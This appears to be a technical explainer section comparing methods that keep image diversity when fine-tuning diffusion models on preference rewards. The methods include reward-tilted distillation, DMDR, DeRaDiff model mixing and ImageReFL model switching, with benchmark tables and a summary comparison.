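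To get a generator that needs only a few denoising steps, some developers train a fast model, the student, to imitate a slower one, the teacher. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) does this by reducing the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's outputs after adding noise to both. A separate network learns to model the student's current outputs. The difference between its predictions and the teacher's gives the direction in which the student's images should change.

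#### Adding a reward to the teacher

Instead of imitating the original teacher $p_T$, the student can imitate a reward-tilted version, $\tilde{p}(x) = p_T(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$. This is the earlier formula for the ideal distribution, with the teacher as the reference and a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the KL divergence gives:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\tilde{p}) = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] + \log Z$$

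The first term matches the student to the original teacher, and the second raises the reward. The third does not depend on the student, so it does not affect training. If the pretrained lighthouse model is the teacher, the student makes only photographs, and $\beta = 1$, the three terms are 0.69, −1.00 and 0.86, which sum to 0.55.

*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) uses this split in Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching Distillation. It first trains the student to match the teacher and then adds the reward. In that paper, $\beta$ multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the pull towards the teacher.

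Multiplying the equation by $-\beta$ gives the KL-penalized reward that ordinary reinforcement learning already uses, plus a constant. Although the method is called distribution matching, its ideal student therefore has the same weakness. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would make sketches of lighthouses only 0.25% of the time.

The student also cannot learn from the tilted teacher to make anything the original teacher never makes. *FlashVSR+* (2026), which uses a reward-tilted teacher to sharpen low-resolution video, treats this limit as an advantage because it keeps the student close to plausible outputs. Its program adds noise to the student's output, uses the teacher to complete the noisy version several times, and gives the highest-reward completions more weight in the target. This requires only each completion's reward, not the reward's gradient.

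*Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) builds on a related form of distillation that matches statistical moments, such as averages, of the student's and teacher's predictions.

#### What the experiments show

*Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced DMDR, which trains on the matching loss and a reward at the same time. In *R_dm*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2026) reproduced DMDR and compared it with their method, GNDMR, which turns the matching loss into a reward and normalizes it within each group.

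The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium include two Fréchet distances, one measured against real COCO photographs and one against the pretrained model's images. DMD2 is an earlier distillation method that does not use a preference reward.

| Model | Denoising steps | HPSv2.1 | FID from photographs | FID from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50 | 27.78 | 20.69 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 31.81 | 29.27 | 9.39 |
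| DMD2 | 4 | 30.44 | 26.64 | 14.63 |
| DMDR | 4 | 30.83 | 26.05 | 16.73 |
| GNDMR | 4 | 31.25 | 24.44 | 13.93 |

DMD2 already had a much higher HPSv2.1 score than the pretrained model, so little of DMDR's increase here may come from the preference reward. The reward made a bigger difference for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where DMD2 scored 26.64 and DMDR 29.50.

All the fine-tuned models in the table produced images that were further from real photographs than the pretrained model's were. Fan and colleagues did not measure variety between images from the same prompt, so we cannot tell from the distances how much of the change came from mode collapse. The DMDR figures come from a competing team's reproduction, and DMDR's developers might have got better results.

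The main reason to use these methods is speed, since four steps take far less computation than 50. But training is more complicated, because the program also has to keep updating the network that models the student's outputs.

### Mixing two models when generating images

Without retraining, a developer can recover some of the variety a model lost in fine-tuning by using the pretrained model for part of generation.

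#### Changing the KL strength afterwards

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, estimate what a model would produce if it had been trained with a different KL strength. They combine the pretrained and fine-tuned distributions as:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\,p_\theta(x)^{\lambda}$$

If the fine-tuned model is ideal for strength $\beta$, the result is ideal for strength $\beta/\lambda$. For example, $\lambda = 0.1$ turns the lighthouse model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ into the model for $\beta = 1$, which raises the share of sketches from 0.25% to 14%.

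Computing this mixture exactly is impractical for a diffusion model, so DeRaDiff applies the formula at every denoising step. When both models use the same amount of noise, the new average is $(1-\lambda)$ times the pretrained model's average plus $\lambda$ times the fine-tuned model's. This resembles annealed importance guidance, except that $\lambda$ stays constant across steps.

Manujith and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with six KL strengths and used each model to estimate the others' scores. For $\lambda$ up to 1, the average error was 0.15% for PickScore, 0.27% for HPSv2 and 0.43% for CLIP.

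These errors look smaller than they are because the scores hardly differ between models. The model trained with a KL strength of 2,000 had a PickScore of 0.2313. For the three models with stronger penalties, DeRaDiff's estimates were off by about 0.0002 on average. Assuming that those models also scored 0.2313 would have given an average error of about 0.0003.

Some better evidence comes from sample images, in which the model trained with a strength of 500 showed signs of reward hacking and DeRaDiff restored much of the detail and style of the model trained with 2,000. But all three scores rate images one at a time, so they do not show whether variety also returned.

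DeRaDiff can still reduce the computation needed to choose a KL strength. Training SDXL once took about 336 GPU hours, so training it at six strengths took about 2,000. A developer could train one model, try several values of $\lambda$ and retrain only at the most promising strength. Generating images with the mixture takes about twice the computation, because every step needs a prediction from both models. Values of $\lambda$ above 1 approximate a weaker penalty, but less accurately, and they can cause artefacts.

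#### Switching models partway through

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) also uses the pretrained model for early steps and the fine-tuned model for later ones, but it switches abruptly between them instead of blending them as annealed importance guidance does. Each step therefore needs only one model, although both must be in memory.

They first tried this with a model trained by the gradient-based method ReFL, then developed ImageReFL, which trains the model specifically for the later steps. ImageReFL adds noise to real images, uses the model to remove it, and trains on the preference score of the result. It also uses the ordinary training loss, which acts as a rough forward KL penalty towards the real images. Every fourth training step uses ordinary ReFL.

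The table shows results for SDXL trained on HPSv2.1. Diversity is the average distance between images from the same prompt, measured with DINO features.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 45.3 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with annealed importance guidance | 37.48 | 1.295 | 42.2 | 0.233 |
| ReFL, switching models | 37.02 | 1.445 | 29.0 | 0.232 |
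| ImageReFL, switching models | 37.00 | 1.519 | 31.7 | 0.212 |

Switching models gave most of the improvement in FID and diversity without new training. ImageReFL had a higher ImageReward score but slightly less variety, so its extra training mainly improved image quality. Only the pretrained model used classifier-free guidance, so the switch also changed the guidance, which may explain part of the improvement.

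People compared rows of images from the same prompt, so they could judge variety as well as quality. ImageReFL had a win rate of 68.5% for diversity and 72.3% for attractiveness against ordinary ReFL on this version of SDXL. People did not compare it with ReFL and switching, so the results don't show whether they also noticed the benefit of the extra training.

Switching also preserves the pretrained model's mistakes in composition. If the early steps put a zebra on the wrong side of a fire hydrant, the later steps are unlikely to move it. The method therefore suits rewards for style and detail better than rewards for the number or position of objects.

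### Choosing and combining methods

A developer who already has a fine-tuned model can start by switching or mixing models, since this needs no training. If the outputs are varied enough and still reach the required reward, a distribution-level reward may be unnecessary.

A distribution-level reward is more useful when the product can run only one model, or when the reward depends on composition. It is also worth trying if the best KL penalty still leaves too little variety at the required reward. It adds little computation, but choosing the weight, features and reference set will probably take more effort.

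If real images match what users request, adding ordinary training on them is a simple alternative. GARDO is a reasonable choice for pass/fail rewards, especially if the developer has no suitable reference set. Distillation with a reward makes the most sense if the developer needs a fast generator anyway.

Many of these methods can work together because they change different parts of the process. A distribution-level reward changes the advantages, forward KL changes the loss, D2-Align and ArtifactReward change the preference score, and switching changes how the finished model generates images. A distribution-level reward with a fixed reference could also limit the gradual drift that GARDO's changing reference allows, though He and colleagues did not test this.

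Combining DRIFT with the DreamSim term would achieve little, because both reward the same thing. Developers testing any combination should remove one part at a time and compare the results at equal reward.

In the table, "acts per prompt" means that the method constrains or compares the outputs for each prompt separately.

| Method | Needs real data | Needs a feature network | Acts per prompt | Added cost | Evidence on variety |
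|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-level reward, Passaro and colleagues | No | Not for MMD | Yes for MMD and DreamSim, partly for Fréchet | Up to 9% per training step | Higher diversity at equal GenEval score, three seeds |
| DRIFT and DiverseGRPO | No | Yes | Yes | Comparing every pair of images in a group | DRIFT: 36% higher DreamSim diversity on average in one setting |
| GARDO | No | Yes, plus two extra scores | Yes | Features and extra scores for each image | Diversity of 24.95, or 19.98 without the multiplier |
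| Forward KL, as in DDRL | Real data or pretrained samples | No | Yes, but real captions often have one image | Extra training batches | Indirect, from control tasks |
| DMDR and reward-tilted distillation | Not for DMDR | No | Yes | A second network during training | FID only, no comparison within prompts |
| DeRaDiff | No | No | Yes | Two predictions per denoising step | Sample images and single-image scores |
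| ImageReFL | Yes | No | Yes | Two models in memory | Diversity of 0.212, compared with 0.153 for ReFL |
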